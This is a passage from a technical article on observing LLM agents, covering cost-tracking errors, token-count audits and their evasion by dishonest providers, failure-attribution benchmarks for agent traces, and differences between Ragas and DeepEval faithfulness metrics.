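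Langfuse's own integrations subtract cached tokens. But if a gateway adds an extra field to OpenAI's usage data, such as a cost, Langfuse no longer recognises the format and stores the numbers without subtracting. Langfuse also subtracts cached tokens from counts in OpenTelemetry attributes, which is correct only if the library recorded a count that included them. If the library copied Anthropic's count, which already excludes cached tokens, subtracting them again would make the cost too low.

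Whole calls can also appear twice. If the shop's application and its gateway both report to the same Langfuse project, each model call produces two records and the refund run appears to cost $0.044. Langfuse advises reporting each request through only one of them, preferably the application, because its records include the agent's other steps.

Streaming can cause a tool to undercount tokens and cost. A provider that streams a reply sends it in pieces as the model writes it, usually with the usage totals in the last piece. Some providers include the totals only on request. If the user closes the chat halfway through a reply, the tool may never receive the totals, but the provider may still bill for the tokens generated up to that point.

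Retries can make token counts too low or too high. A wrapper around the whole retry loop may record only the last attempt and miss an earlier one that the provider billed because it finished after the application stopped waiting. A tool that estimates tokens for every attempt may count tokens for requests that the provider rejected before running the model.

*Beyond a Better Score* (2026), a study of agents that develop machine-learning models, had to estimate missing figures for 164 requests. It reconstructed the length of each prompt and based its estimates on up to eight similarly sized calls to the same model. Where the amount of cached input was unknown, it used the ordinary price and labelled this as an assumption. Few dashboards show as clearly which part of a total is estimated.

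### Unmatched names and outdated prices

A tool can count tokens correctly and still report the wrong cost if it doesn't match the model's name to the right price. Gateways may add a prefix to the name, Amazon Bedrock reports identifiers that include a region, and fine-tuned models have suffixes. If no entry in the price table matches, the tool records no cost for the call. A partial match can be worse, as Langfuse points out, because the tool may apply the price of a similarly named model without warning. Names can also vary within one service. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a reseller that returned a dated name for GPT-6 Astra in 101 of 185 responses and the undated name in the rest. A price entry that matched only the undated name would have left more than half of these calls without a recorded cost. Developers can find such calls by grouping costs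 by model and looking for models with tokens but no cost.

The price per token can also depend on input length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cost more per token when the input exceeds 200,000 tokens, so a tool that stores one price per model underestimates the cost of these requests. Langfuse supports conditional prices for such cases.

Prices also change. Langfuse checks providers' documentation daily and includes approved changes in its next release, but a company that runs its own copy keeps the old prices until it upgrades or enters new ones. Langfuse calculates each cost when the call arrives and doesn't revise it later, so old calls correctly keep their old prices, but any pricing mistakes remain too. If a company corrects a wrong price in June, its chart will show a change in spending that month even if its usage stayed the same.

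The total may also omit costs other than the agent's own model calls. Langfuse, for example, includes the price of a paid search service only if a developer adds it. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse biological images, accounts for its LLM judge separately from the agents. A team that scores every reply with a judge may want to check whether its "cost per run" includes the scoring.

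### Checking against the invoice

Langfuse recommends comparing one day's tracked cost with the provider's invoice. If the dashboard's total is higher, the likely causes are duplicate calls, overlapping counts or cached tokens priced at the full rate. If it is lower, usage data may be missing, or the tool may have failed to price some models or to apply the higher rates for long requests. In *BIABench*, some agents spread a run over several sessions, and the researchers' own counts missed part of the usage. The provider's billing record included it, so the benchmark used the billed amounts for those agents.

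Developers should compare token counts by model and type as well as dollars, because opposite errors can cancel out. If the shop's tool prices all input at the full rate but loses the usage data for 45% of runs, its average cost per run will be 0.55 × $0.040 = $0.022, which is correct. An invoice also doesn't list customers or features, so developers can use it to check the total but not how the tool divided that total among them.

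A more basic limitation is that the usage field and the invoice normally come from the same company, so if it overstates a count, both will show the same wrong number.

A customer can detect overcharging by comparing the bill with published prices and reported token counts, but this check can't confirm that the counts are correct. Lin and colleagues sent the same prompts to GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service and ten commercial third-party gateways. Eight gateways charged the amount implied by the published prices and their reported token counts, while the other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% too much. However, one of the eight reported 365,097 output tokens, compared with 201,060 from OpenAI. The matching charge doesn't show whether its answers were longer, perhaps because another model wrote them, or its count was wrong.

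Wu and colleagues compared the input token counts reported by 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with those from the official service. The counts should be nearly the same for identical requests, but five resellers reported roughly 4,200 to 60,000 more tokens. For one question, the official count was 36 and one reseller's was 4,418. This reseller showed customers their account balance, and its deductions matched its reported usage to the cent. Its customers therefore paid for the extra tokens, and they would have seen nothing unusual if they had compared the charge with the usage data.

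Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the reseller had added long instructions of its own to every request or had altered the count. They didn't choose the resellers at random, so five out of 20 is not an estimate for the whole market. They could detect the surplus only because the official service supplied a second count. A developer who buys directly from a model's provider has no second count, but can roughly check the provider's count for text they can see.

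### Hidden reasoning tokens

Users can't count hidden reasoning tokens, even roughly. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured about 25 reasoning tokens for every answer token with OpenAI's o3 and 46 with o3-mini, so more than 95% of the output users paid for was hidden from them. One reason for providers to hide this text is that competitors could use it to train similar models.

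Wang and colleagues propose PALACE, a method that predicts the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. They trained four small language models to do this and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 33% of the true length. Depending on the model and subject, 34% to 88% of predictions were correct. With errors this large, PALACE could hardly detect a 20% overcharge on a single request. Training it also requires examples of complete reasoning from the provider.

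#### CoIn

CoIn (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires more cooperation from the provider. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks and uses a model that the auditor chose to convert each token and each block into an embedding. It then computes a hash (a short code that changes if the data changes) for each token's embeddings and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. Giving this final hash to the auditor commits the provider to a particular set of tokens. The auditor can later request a sample of embeddings and check that they lead to the same final hash.

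A dishonest provider could still commit to meaningless filler, so CoIn uses two small neural networks to check whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. If the blocks checked so far don't pass, the auditor examines more. CoIn flags the provider if these further checks don't lead to a pass either.

CoIn's headline detection rate of up to 94.7% is an average over several kinds of filler when the provider added three fabricated tokens for every genuine one. When only 10% of the tokens were fabricated, the rate was 40.1%. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider gains less from small inflation, but 10% of a large customer's bill could still be a lot of money. CoIn also sometimes flags honest responses, and the provider then has to show the user the original reasoning.

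#### How a provider could evade the audits

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the CoIn audit against a provider that tries to pass it while overstating its token count. The provider can run CoIn's networks itself before committing, and submit only reasoning that they accept. The most effective attack repeatedly added copies of the complete genuine reasoning. CoIn accepted the copies because they were as relevant to the answer as the originals, and the reported token count rose by 1,469% on average without detection. At that rate, an honest charge of $100 for reasoning would become $1,569.

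This result doesn't contradict the 94.7% detection rate, because Sun and colleagues did not test filler that a provider had chosen because it would pass. The hashes show that the provider hasn't changed the reasoning since committing to it, but not that the model generated it for that request. An auditor could reject exact duplicates, but the same attack still reached 687% after small changes to each copy, and another version reached 985%.

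PALACE can also be manipulated. Rewriting answers to be longer raised its predictions by 30%, which would let a provider report that much more reasoning without looking more suspicious. Hoque and colleagues also tampered with the training examples so that a chosen phrase in the answer raised the prediction by 247%.

These experiments show that passing either audit is weak evidence of an honest count if the provider knows how the audit works. They tested what a dishonest provider could do, using public datasets of reasoning. They did not examine any company's bills, so they are not evidence that providers overcharge.

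Showing users the reasoning would not fully solve the problem, because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a statistical test that compares reported counts with expected ones over many responses. The test detected several kinds of misreporting within about 70 responses. Hoque and colleagues evaded it by adding 10,000 tokens to the reported count for every tenth response and subtracting 41 from each of the others. The small negative errors kept the test below its alarm threshold, even though the provider overreported by a net 9,631 tokens per ten responses, making the total 50.85% too high.

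When the auditor chose CoIn's scoring network only after the provider had committed, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%. A stronger defence would tie the token count to the computation itself. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that providers supply cryptographic proofs for a small random sample of requests. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes linking each charge to a verified record of the model's execution, from which an auditor could recalculate the bill. A developer can't add either method to a tracing tool without the provider's cooperation.

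## Whether a trace shows where a run went wrong

Suppose the customer with the broken kettle has two recent orders, K-2207 for the kettle and K-2270 for a toaster. The order lookup correctly returns both, but in the second model call the agent picks K-2270, the toaster order. The refund tool accepts the request, and in the third model call the agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way. No span records an error, because each tool did what the agent requested.

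Detecting this failure means establishing that the run went wrong. Naming the responsible component means attributing the failure to the model rather than, say, the order lookup. Finding the step where the failure began means identifying the second model call. Finding the step is usually the most useful of the three, because a developer who knows only that the model was at fault must still examine three model calls.

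Researchers use "failure attribution" to mean the search for the responsible component and step, but they define the step differently. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines it as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) defines it as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. Suppose the shop adds a check that compares the order number with the customer's message before payment, and the check wrongly accepts K-2270. The responsible step is still the second model call under the first definition, but it is the check under the second, because the run could have recovered until then.

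### Finding the step in constructed failures

*TelemetrySuffBench*, published in August 2026, tests a failure much like the wrong refund. The researchers generated 312 traces of workflows that update one record, such as an order, and then verify the result. Nothing goes wrong in 96 of them. In the other 216, one component selects a reference to the wrong record. The reference is valid, so the run continues normally until a later step looks it up in a registry that maps references to records. The workflow then successfully updates the wrong record, and a final check finds the mismatch. Because the researchers inserted each mistake, they know where it began. They spread the mistakes evenly over nine kinds of component, including planning, memory and tool calls.

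Five models each read six views of every trace, which differ only in the fields they include. For each view, the model reported whether the run had failed and, if so, which component and step introduced the fault. The table gives the range across the models. F1 combines the share of reported failures that were real with the share of real failures that the model reported.

| View | Fields it keeps | Detection (F1) | Correct step |
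|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything except the hidden labels | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Content-redacted | Identities, statuses and links between steps | 78.9–100% | 0.5% or less |
| Metadata | Event types, statuses, links, tool names and arguments | 99.5–100% | 0.5% or less |
| OpenTelemetry-compatible | Fields with a direct equivalent in the convention | 99.5–100% | 0.5% or less |
| OpenInference-compatible | The same fields as the OpenTelemetry view | 99.5–100% | 0.5% or less |
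| Structural | Order, event types, statuses and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |

With the full trace, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 found the step where the run went wrong in 97.2% of the faulty runs, GPT-5.5 in 90.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 84.7% and Qwen 3.7 Max in only 33.8%. The full traces contained enough evidence to find the step in nearly all of these runs, but not every model could use it.

With the metadata view and the two compatible views, the models still detected nearly every failure but almost never found where it began. Between 97.9% and 99.0% of their answers pointed to the symptom, the update of the wrong record. The models named the right component only about 11% of the time, no better than guessing among nine equally common components.

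The detection scores would probably be lower for the refund agent. Every faulty run in the benchmark ends with a failed check, and these views include the check's status, so a model could use that status to detect the failure. The refund run has no such check. The lowest scores in the table are also worse than they look, because a model that called every trace faulty would get an F1 of 81.8%.

#### Which fields the models needed

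The researchers then divided the fields into seven groups and removed one group at a time from 216 of the traces, 144 of them faulty. With all seven groups, the five models found the step that went wrong in 40.3% to 100% of the faulty runs. Without the decision content, which records the reference a component selected, none of the models found that step in any faulty run. In 98.1% of these cases, they picked the step that looked up the reference instead of the one that selected it. Without the registry and other records of where information came from, accuracy fell to between 9.0% and 66.0%.

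More data did not always help. Models scored 86.1% to 100% on a version with only four groups (identities, decisions, the registry, and the values compared in the final check). Qwen 3.7 Max had scored 40.3% with all seven groups, so removing three more than doubled its accuracy. Every model scored zero on a version with only tool inputs and outputs, the final check and the error status.

These results suggest that the refund agent's trace should record the choice of K-2270 in the second model call, along with the lookup result that shows what K-2270 and K-2207 are. Extra detail about the payment would describe the consequences of the mistake but not show where it began.

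#### Identical traces with different causes

The 216 faulty traces form 108 pairs. The two traces in each pair have the same task and outcome, but their mistakes began in different components. When the researchers removed the decision content, the traces in each pair became identical. Any answer that is right for one is then wrong for the other, so no method could exceed 50% accuracy.

The refund agent could produce such a pair if the shop split it into a planner that identifies the order and a second agent that requests the refund. In one run, the planner wrongly picks the toaster. In another, it correctly picks the kettle, but the second agent switches to the toaster. If the trace omits what the planner passed on, both runs can leave the same record. That record supports only the answer that the faulty step is unknown, so a model that blamed the planner would be guessing, even when it was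 right.

To test whether models would abstain, the researchers gave them 72 pairs of identical traces that kept as much other detail as possible. The prompt told the models to report insufficient evidence if the trace did not identify one step. The table shows how often the models named a step anyway, both with this prompt and with one that also told them to rule out alternative explanations first.

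| Model | Basic prompt | Prompt to eliminate alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

The stricter prompt also made some models too cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 34.0% of the traces that did identify the step, up from 24.3%. When the identical traces contained very little detail, no model named a step under any prompt. The traces that misled the models had plenty of detail but lacked the one fact needed to identify the step. A developer could test an automatic diagnosis feature for this problem by deleting the model outputs from a trace and checking whether the feature still names a cause.

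#### What the benchmark leaves open

The faults are synthetic and nearly all of one kind. The researchers repeated the main tests on 216 new traces and got similar results, but these traces came from the same generator as the originals. They also tested a second kind of mistake, in which a component accepts conflicting evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol found the right step in 92% of these runs with the full trace and in none without the decision content. This test used only 25 faulty traces and one model.

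The "OpenTelemetry-compatible" view contains a conservative selection of generic fields, so results from it do not apply to every application that uses OpenTelemetry. Developers can choose to record messages and tool results, which may include the missing decision.

### Failures that arose during ordinary tasks

The same five models did far worse on failures that arose naturally. *TelemetrySuffBench* tested them on 218 traces from TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues' benchmark. The models found the labelled step in 9.6% to 24.3% of runs when the content was included, and in none when it was redacted. The study cut each model request to 3,000 characters, which may have removed useful evidence. But natural failures are probably harder anyway, because a run can contain several mistakes, some of which the agents later correct.

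#### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues created Who&When, an earlier benchmark with 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could reproduce the labels from logs of what the agents had written.

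Its best results, from different methods, were 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step where the run went wrong. GPT-4o identified agents best when it read the whole log at once, and steps best when it read one step at a time. Reading the whole log gave the right step in 8.7% of cases on average, less than the 11.6% expected from random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero.

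These results date from 2025, and newer models can do better. Even then, the diagnoses were more useful together than individually. For the one hand-built system in the benchmark, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. The combined diagnoses might therefore help a developer decide which agent to improve, even if each one is too unreliable to trust alone.

#### TraceElephant

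Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote, but not the full prompt and context it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from outputs alone. They built TraceElephant from 220 failed runs of three systems on web research and software repair tasks, and recorded each agent's complete input along with metadata such as the agents' configuration and the system's design. A diagnostic agent with access to the correct answer to the task then searched different versions of these traces.

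| Evidence available | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline figure, a 76% improvement in finding the step where a run went wrong, is a relative gain, equal to 13 percentage points. Inputs matter because the same output can have different causes. If the refund trace stored only what the model wrote, a developer would see that it chose order K-2270 but couldn't tell whether the lookup had returned both orders or only the toaster order.

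Even with full traces, the method missed the step where the run went wrong in about 70% of runs. In Magentic-One, one of the three systems, it found 52% of the failures that began in the last third of a run but only 8% of those that began in the first third. An early mistake often has no visible effect until much later. The mistake in the refund run also comes before its visible effects, although that run is much shorter.

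Some of these misses may be defensible. Before discussing their labels, the experts agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that experts can reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure because they make different assumptions about how the task should have been done. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, therefore keeps several annotators' views of each run. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some runs in Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, also have more than one acceptable answer.

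#### AgentRx

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) labelled the first failure that the agent did not recover from in each of 170 failed runs. Its three annotators agreed closely on a sample of 30 runs (mean kappa 0.89). Of these studies, it is the closest to the refund example, because its benchmark includes 39 runs of a retail agent that cancels, returns and exchanges orders.

Their diagnostic method, also called AgentRx, uses a language model to write rules from tool descriptions, company policies and the earlier steps of the run. One rule requires the number of T-shirts an agent reports to match the number the tool returned. AgentRx checks the rules at each step and passes any violations, with the evidence, to an LLM judge, which names the step and the type of failure. The table compares AgentRx with a judge that reads the run without this help, and both use GPT-5.

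| Runs | Number of runs | Median steps | Correct step, judge alone | Correct step, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail orders | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from earlier benchmarks | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Accuracy is highest where runs are shortest, so an average over all 170 runs would depend heavily on how many short ones the benchmark contains. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because each AgentRx figure is the best of several configurations scored on the same runs. The best configuration also differs between groups. For the cloud incidents, it used a checklist of failure types and no rule violations.

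A real rule violation may not be the step where a run went wrong. In one run, an agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. Much later, a safety filter blocked a request, and AgentRx identified the blocked request as the failure instead of the earlier mistake. In the retail runs, the most common cause of failure was missing information about what the customer wanted, which the annotators found in 13 of the 39 failures. AgentRx's judge did not assign this label to any of the 13 in the two configurations that Barke and colleagues broke down by cause.

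More specialised methods continue to improve accuracy. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that filters out irrelevant steps before diagnosis, and reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 50.0% in identifying the step. This is a large improvement on the early results, but a developer relying on it would still start at the wrong step half the time.

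### Faults in tools and connections

An agent can also fail because something around it breaks. *When Agentic Executions Fail* studies such failures by injecting ten kinds of fault into five applications. The faults include an unavailable tool, a 15-second delay, a corrupted result, and a guardrail that approves a request it should block. The researchers ran each application on five inputs, once with each fault and once without any, which produced 250 faulty and 25 normal traces. They removed all signs of the injection from the Langfuse traces.

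The study tested how well five models could identify the fault from a condensed version of each trace. The best, DeepSeek-v4-pro, identified the right fault in 24.8% of faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It identified the right component in 31% of the runs where the fault had a labelled location. It got both right in 22%. The other four models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the study gives little indication of how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

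The results varied widely between faults. DeepSeek-v4-pro listed an unavailable tool among its three most likely explanations in 24 of 25 cases, because the span contained an explicit error. It listed the faulty guardrail in only one of 25, because a false "pass" looks the same as a real one unless the reader knows that the request broke a rule.

Some other scores were low even though the trace contained the evidence. The loop fault left at least three calls with the same tool name and input, but DeepSeek-v4-pro listed it in only two of 25 cases. A few lines of code could count repeated calls, though the researchers did not test such a detector. Developers would probably do better to use simple rules for delays, repetitions and explicit errors before asking a model.

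Comparing a faulty trace with a normal run of the same input also helped identify some faults. With the comparison, Qwen3-14B ranked the right fault in its top three more often, by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and 35 points for slow tools. The comparison did not help with the guardrail fault, because the normal run also contained a "pass".

A model's diagnosis can also change when it is repeated. When the researchers reran DeepSeek-v4-pro with its randomness setting at zero, its first choice differed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy stayed within a percentage point.

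### Testing a suspected cause by running it again

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, the researchers know the cause of a failure because they inserted it, whereas someone reading an ordinary trace has to infer the cause from what happened before the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a reader cannot tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. The paper proposes restoring the agent to an earlier state, changing only the suspected cause and letting the run continue.

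For the wrong refund, the developer could return to the point just after the second model call, replace K-2270 with K-2207 and continue the run. They would have to do this in a test environment so that the shop didn't pay out again. Because the agent can behave differently each time, the developer would also need several runs with and without the change. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) automates a version of this test. It has the agent redo one step and measures how the distribution of final outcomes shifts. Its validation used synthetic cases with known causes, so its accuracy on natural failures is still uncertain.

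When Chen and colleagues gave their diagnostic agent a replay environment, its step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or from 67 to 73 correct runs out of 220. Their method mainly replayed single steps, so more extensive tests might help more.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) scores diagnoses by whether the proposed intervention works, but notes that an effective intervention may not target the earliest cause. For example, if a model chooses the wrong order and refunds it two steps later, a check just before the refund would prevent the wrong payment without correcting the model's choice.

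The test also depends on restoring the earlier state accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 cases, so only a comparison with the original run revealed the error. The copies differed from that run in nine cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the position of the random number generator, and saving it removed every difference.

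This experiment used a fixed procedure instead of a language model, and the final grade was the same in every case. It therefore shows how a replay can be inaccurate but doesn't measure how often this leads to a wrong diagnosis.

Ordinary variation between runs can also look like the effect of a fault. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) present a tool that inserts faults into runs traced with OpenTelemetry. They tested it on ChatDev, a team of software-writing agents, running each of 30 tasks five times per condition. Runs took 48.1 seconds longer on average (median 13.9) when one model call was delayed by a second, and 59.2 seconds longer on average (median 6.6) when one message between agents was delayed by a second.

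Seyedghorban and colleagues attribute the extra time to the delay cascading through later steps. But the averages are far above the medians, which suggests that a few very long runs contributed much of the increase, and ChatDev may sometimes take that long without any fault. Comparing separate sets of fault-free runs would show how much of the difference is ordinary variation, but the results don't include this comparison.

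## Why tools give different scores for the same metric

Suppose the shop wants to check whether its agent's replies are faithful to the refund policy, and fails any reply that scores below 0.8. In one run, the agent tells the customer that broken items qualify for a full refund, that the money will go back to the original card, that the customer doesn't need to return the kettle, and that the money will arrive within five working days. The policy supports the first three claims but doesn't mention how long payments take, so it neither supports nor contradicts the fourth.

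Two tools can classify all four claims in this reply correctly and still report different scores for faithfulness. One divides the number of supported claims by the total, which gives 3/4 = 0.75, and the reply fails. The other counts every claim the policy doesn't contradict, so the score is 4/4 = 1.0 and the reply passes.

An evaluator of this kind selects fields from the trace, inserts them into a prompt, has a model split the answer into claims and judge each one, extracts the verdicts from the model's reply, and averages them into a score. Tools can differ at every step.

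### Selecting the evidence and splitting the answer

Ragas and DeepEval take the user's input, the answer and the retrieved context, but the developer decides which parts of the trace go into these fields. Suppose the reply also states the refund amount, $39, which the agent got from the order lookup. If the context field contains only the policy, it supports three of the five claims, and a tool that counts supported claims gives 0.6. If the field also contains the lookup result, it supports four of the five and the score is 0.8, just enough to pass. A tool that counts claims the context doesn't contradict gives 1.0 in both cases.

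DeepEval can also limit the evidence used to check an answer. According to DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, the `truths_extraction_limit` setting caps the number of facts that the judge model extracts from the context, starting with the most important. If the cap excludes a fact that contradicts a claim, the claim can count as truthful. Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, documents the same setting on its own platform as a cap on facts from the answer, probably by mistake.

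The prompt then defines what counts as a claim and as support. DeepEval lets developers replace its default prompts, so two teams can use the same version of the same metric with different instructions. Meshkov (2026) warns in *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* that reordering the criteria in a scoring prompt, or adding examples, can move scores by several points on a ten-point scale.

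There is also no single correct way to split an answer into claims. Meshkov gives the example of a sentence stating that Paris, founded in the 3rd century BC, has been the capital of France since 987. One model might extract the claim that Paris became the capital in 987, while another might extract the vaguer and more easily supported claim that France had a capital in 987.

The score for the same reply also depends on how many claims the model splits it into. If a model merged two of the refund agent's claims into "the money will reach your original card within five working days", the merged claim would lack full support, and the score would fall from 3/4 to 2/3. Splitting the reply into six claims, five of them supported, would give 0.83 and a pass.

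### Judging the claims

Ragas uses the stricter of the two rules. Ragas' *Faithfulness* gives the formula as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims that the retrieved context supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

A claim counts as supported if the judge can infer it from the context. Ragas therefore gives the refund reply 0.75. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* uses the same formula and credits Ragas with popularising it. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from retrieved documents.) The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also defines faithfulness this way.

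DeepEval's formula looks almost identical:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{truthful claims}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

However, DeepEval defines a truthful claim as one that does not contradict any fact in the retrieved context, so the refund reply gets 1.0. Developers can turn on `penalize_ambiguous_claims`, which is off by default, to stop ambiguous claims from counting as faithful. If the judge then labels the delivery time as ambiguous, the score drops to 0.75.

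The two rules agree when an answer contradicts its source. In an example from Ragas, the context gives Einstein's birth date as 14 March 1879, but the answer gives 20 March. The answer also correctly states that he was born in Germany, so it scores 0.5 under either rule. The rules differ when a model adds plausible details that the documents don't mention, which is a common form of hallucination. An answer containing only such details could score 0 in Ragas and 1.0 in DeepEval.

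#### Conflicting descriptions and changes between versions

DeepEval's documentation is inconsistent about which claims count as truthful. The metric's page defines them as claims that the context doesn't contradict, but according to the FAQ on the same page, only claims that the context supports count. Confident AI's description of the metric on its platform also refers to supported claims. The first definition probably describes the default behaviour, because `penalize_ambiguous_claims` would have little purpose if DeepEval already excluded ambiguous claims.

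Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations*, in a version from May 2025, describes the last step of Ragas' calculation as dividing the number of contradicting statements by the total number of statements. Taken literally, this would give a perfectly faithful answer a score of 0. The description doesn't match Ragas' own formula and is probably a mistake, but a developer who relied on it would think a high score meant an unfaithful answer. The safest way to find out which rule an installed tool follows is to run a short example, like the refund reply, through it.

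TruLens calls its equivalent metric groundedness. *CCRS* (2025) describes it as faithfulness to the context and lists it as part of TruLens' "RAG Triad", along with answer relevance and context relevance. This definition doesn't specify how to count a claim that the context doesn't mention, so a score of either 0.75 or 1.0 would fit it. Here too, a developer would have to test the installed version.

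The counting rules have stayed the same while other parts of the tools have changed. The Ragas formula dates from the original 2023 paper and still appeared in the documentation in May 2026. By then, Ragas had introduced a new programming interface and planned to deprecate the old one in version 0.4 and remove it in version 1.0. DeepEval 4.0 came out around June 2026, according to an announcement above Ip's *LLM-as-a-Judge in 2026*. In October, DeepEval's documentation still defined a truthful claim as one without a contradiction. Confident AI used the same definition in much older documentation, when the default judge was a GPT-4 model from January 2024. The default is now GPT-5.4, so an upgrade may have changed the judge for developers who never chose one.

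#### Other ways to count the fourth claim

Some evaluators let the judge return a third verdict, "unsure". Meshkov describes two ways to score it. One leaves uncertain claims out, which gives the refund reply 3/3 = 1.0. The other counts each as half a supported claim, which gives 3.5/4 = 0.875. AX Foundry's Axion library has a strict mode that subtracts a full point for a claim without evidence, the same penalty as for a contradiction. If each supported claim adds one point, the refund reply gets (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

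DeepEval itself now offers three evaluation modes. By default, an LLM extracts and judges the claims. In the hybrid mode, an LLM extracts the claims and a separate model called Jev assigns each one a probability. Claims above 0.65 count as truthful, those below 0.35 as contradictory, and the rest as borderline.

In the third mode, `system_one`, Jev doesn't divide the answer into claims at all. It assesses whether the context supports every claim, whether the answer avoids contradictions, and how much of the answer has a basis in the context. The first question has a weight of two and the others have a weight of one. For the refund reply, ideal answers would be 0, 1 and perhaps 0.75, giving

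$$\frac{2 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.75}{4} \approx 0.44$$

Jev's actual probabilities would be less clear-cut. But if it fully rejected the first statement, the score could not exceed 0.5, whatever its answer to the third. Changing the mode could therefore take the same reply from a perfect score to a clear failure.

| Rule for the claim that the policy doesn't mention | Where it applies | Score | Result at 0.8 |
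|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as unsupported | Ragas; DeepEval with the ambiguity penalty | 0.75 | Fail |
| Counts as truthful | DeepEval by default | 1.0 | Pass |
| Left out of the total | A variant that Meshkov describes | 1.0 | Pass |
| Counts as half | A variant that Meshkov describes | 0.875 | Pass |
| Subtracts a point | AX Foundry's strict mode | 0.5 | Fail |
| Lowers the answers to weighted questions | DeepEval's `system_one` mode | about 0.44 | Fail |

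A threshold that works for one rule may therefore be wrong for another. In *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024) derive thresholds from labelled examples scored with the metric in use.

### Averaging the verdicts

An ordinary average gives every claim the same weight. In one of Meshkov's examples, a medical assistant correctly lists three symptoms of a heart attack and then recommends seeing a therapist, although the context calls for immediate hospitalisation. The answer scores 0.75, which passes a threshold of 0.7. Listing more correct symptoms would raise the score without making the advice safer.

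Meshkov's own method lets the developer choose how much a bad verdict matters. It sorts claims into five levels of support, with weights from 0 to 1, and combines them with a power mean:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of claim $i$ and $n$ is the number of claims. When $p$ is 1, the result is the ordinary average. A large negative $p$ brings the result close to the lowest weight, and a large positive $p$ brings it close to the highest. The method then applies a further penalty for claims with no support. If the verdicts are three fully supported claims and one unsupported claim, the same verdicts score almost 0 at the strictest setting, 0.56 at the middle setting and 0.85 at the most lenient.

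Tools can also differ in how they combine results across a conversation. DeepEval's version of the metric for conversations scores each interaction separately and then averages the scores. Suppose the agent makes a single claim in one interaction, which contradicts the policy, and nine correct claims in the next. DeepEval would give (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, whereas a tool that pooled all ten claims would give 0.9. Neither method is wrong, but a short reply affects the score much more when each interaction is scored separately.

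### Two different measures of answer relevancy

Answer relevancy is meant to measure whether an answer addresses the question. Here the tools differ in the whole procedure. As Muller, Loison and colleagues (2024), in *GroUSE*, describe it, Ragas has a model read the answer and write several questions that the answer might be responding to. It then converts these questions and the user's original question into embeddings and compares them:

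$$\text{answer relevancy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(e_i, e_0)$$

In this formula, $e_0$ is the embedding of the original question, $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$th generated question, and $N$ is the number of generated questions. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Datadog gave the same definition in 2025.

DeepEval, in Muller and colleagues' description, divides the answer into statements and uses a judge to decide which ones are relevant:

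$$\text{answer relevancy} = \frac{\text{relevant statements}}{\text{all statements in the answer}}$$

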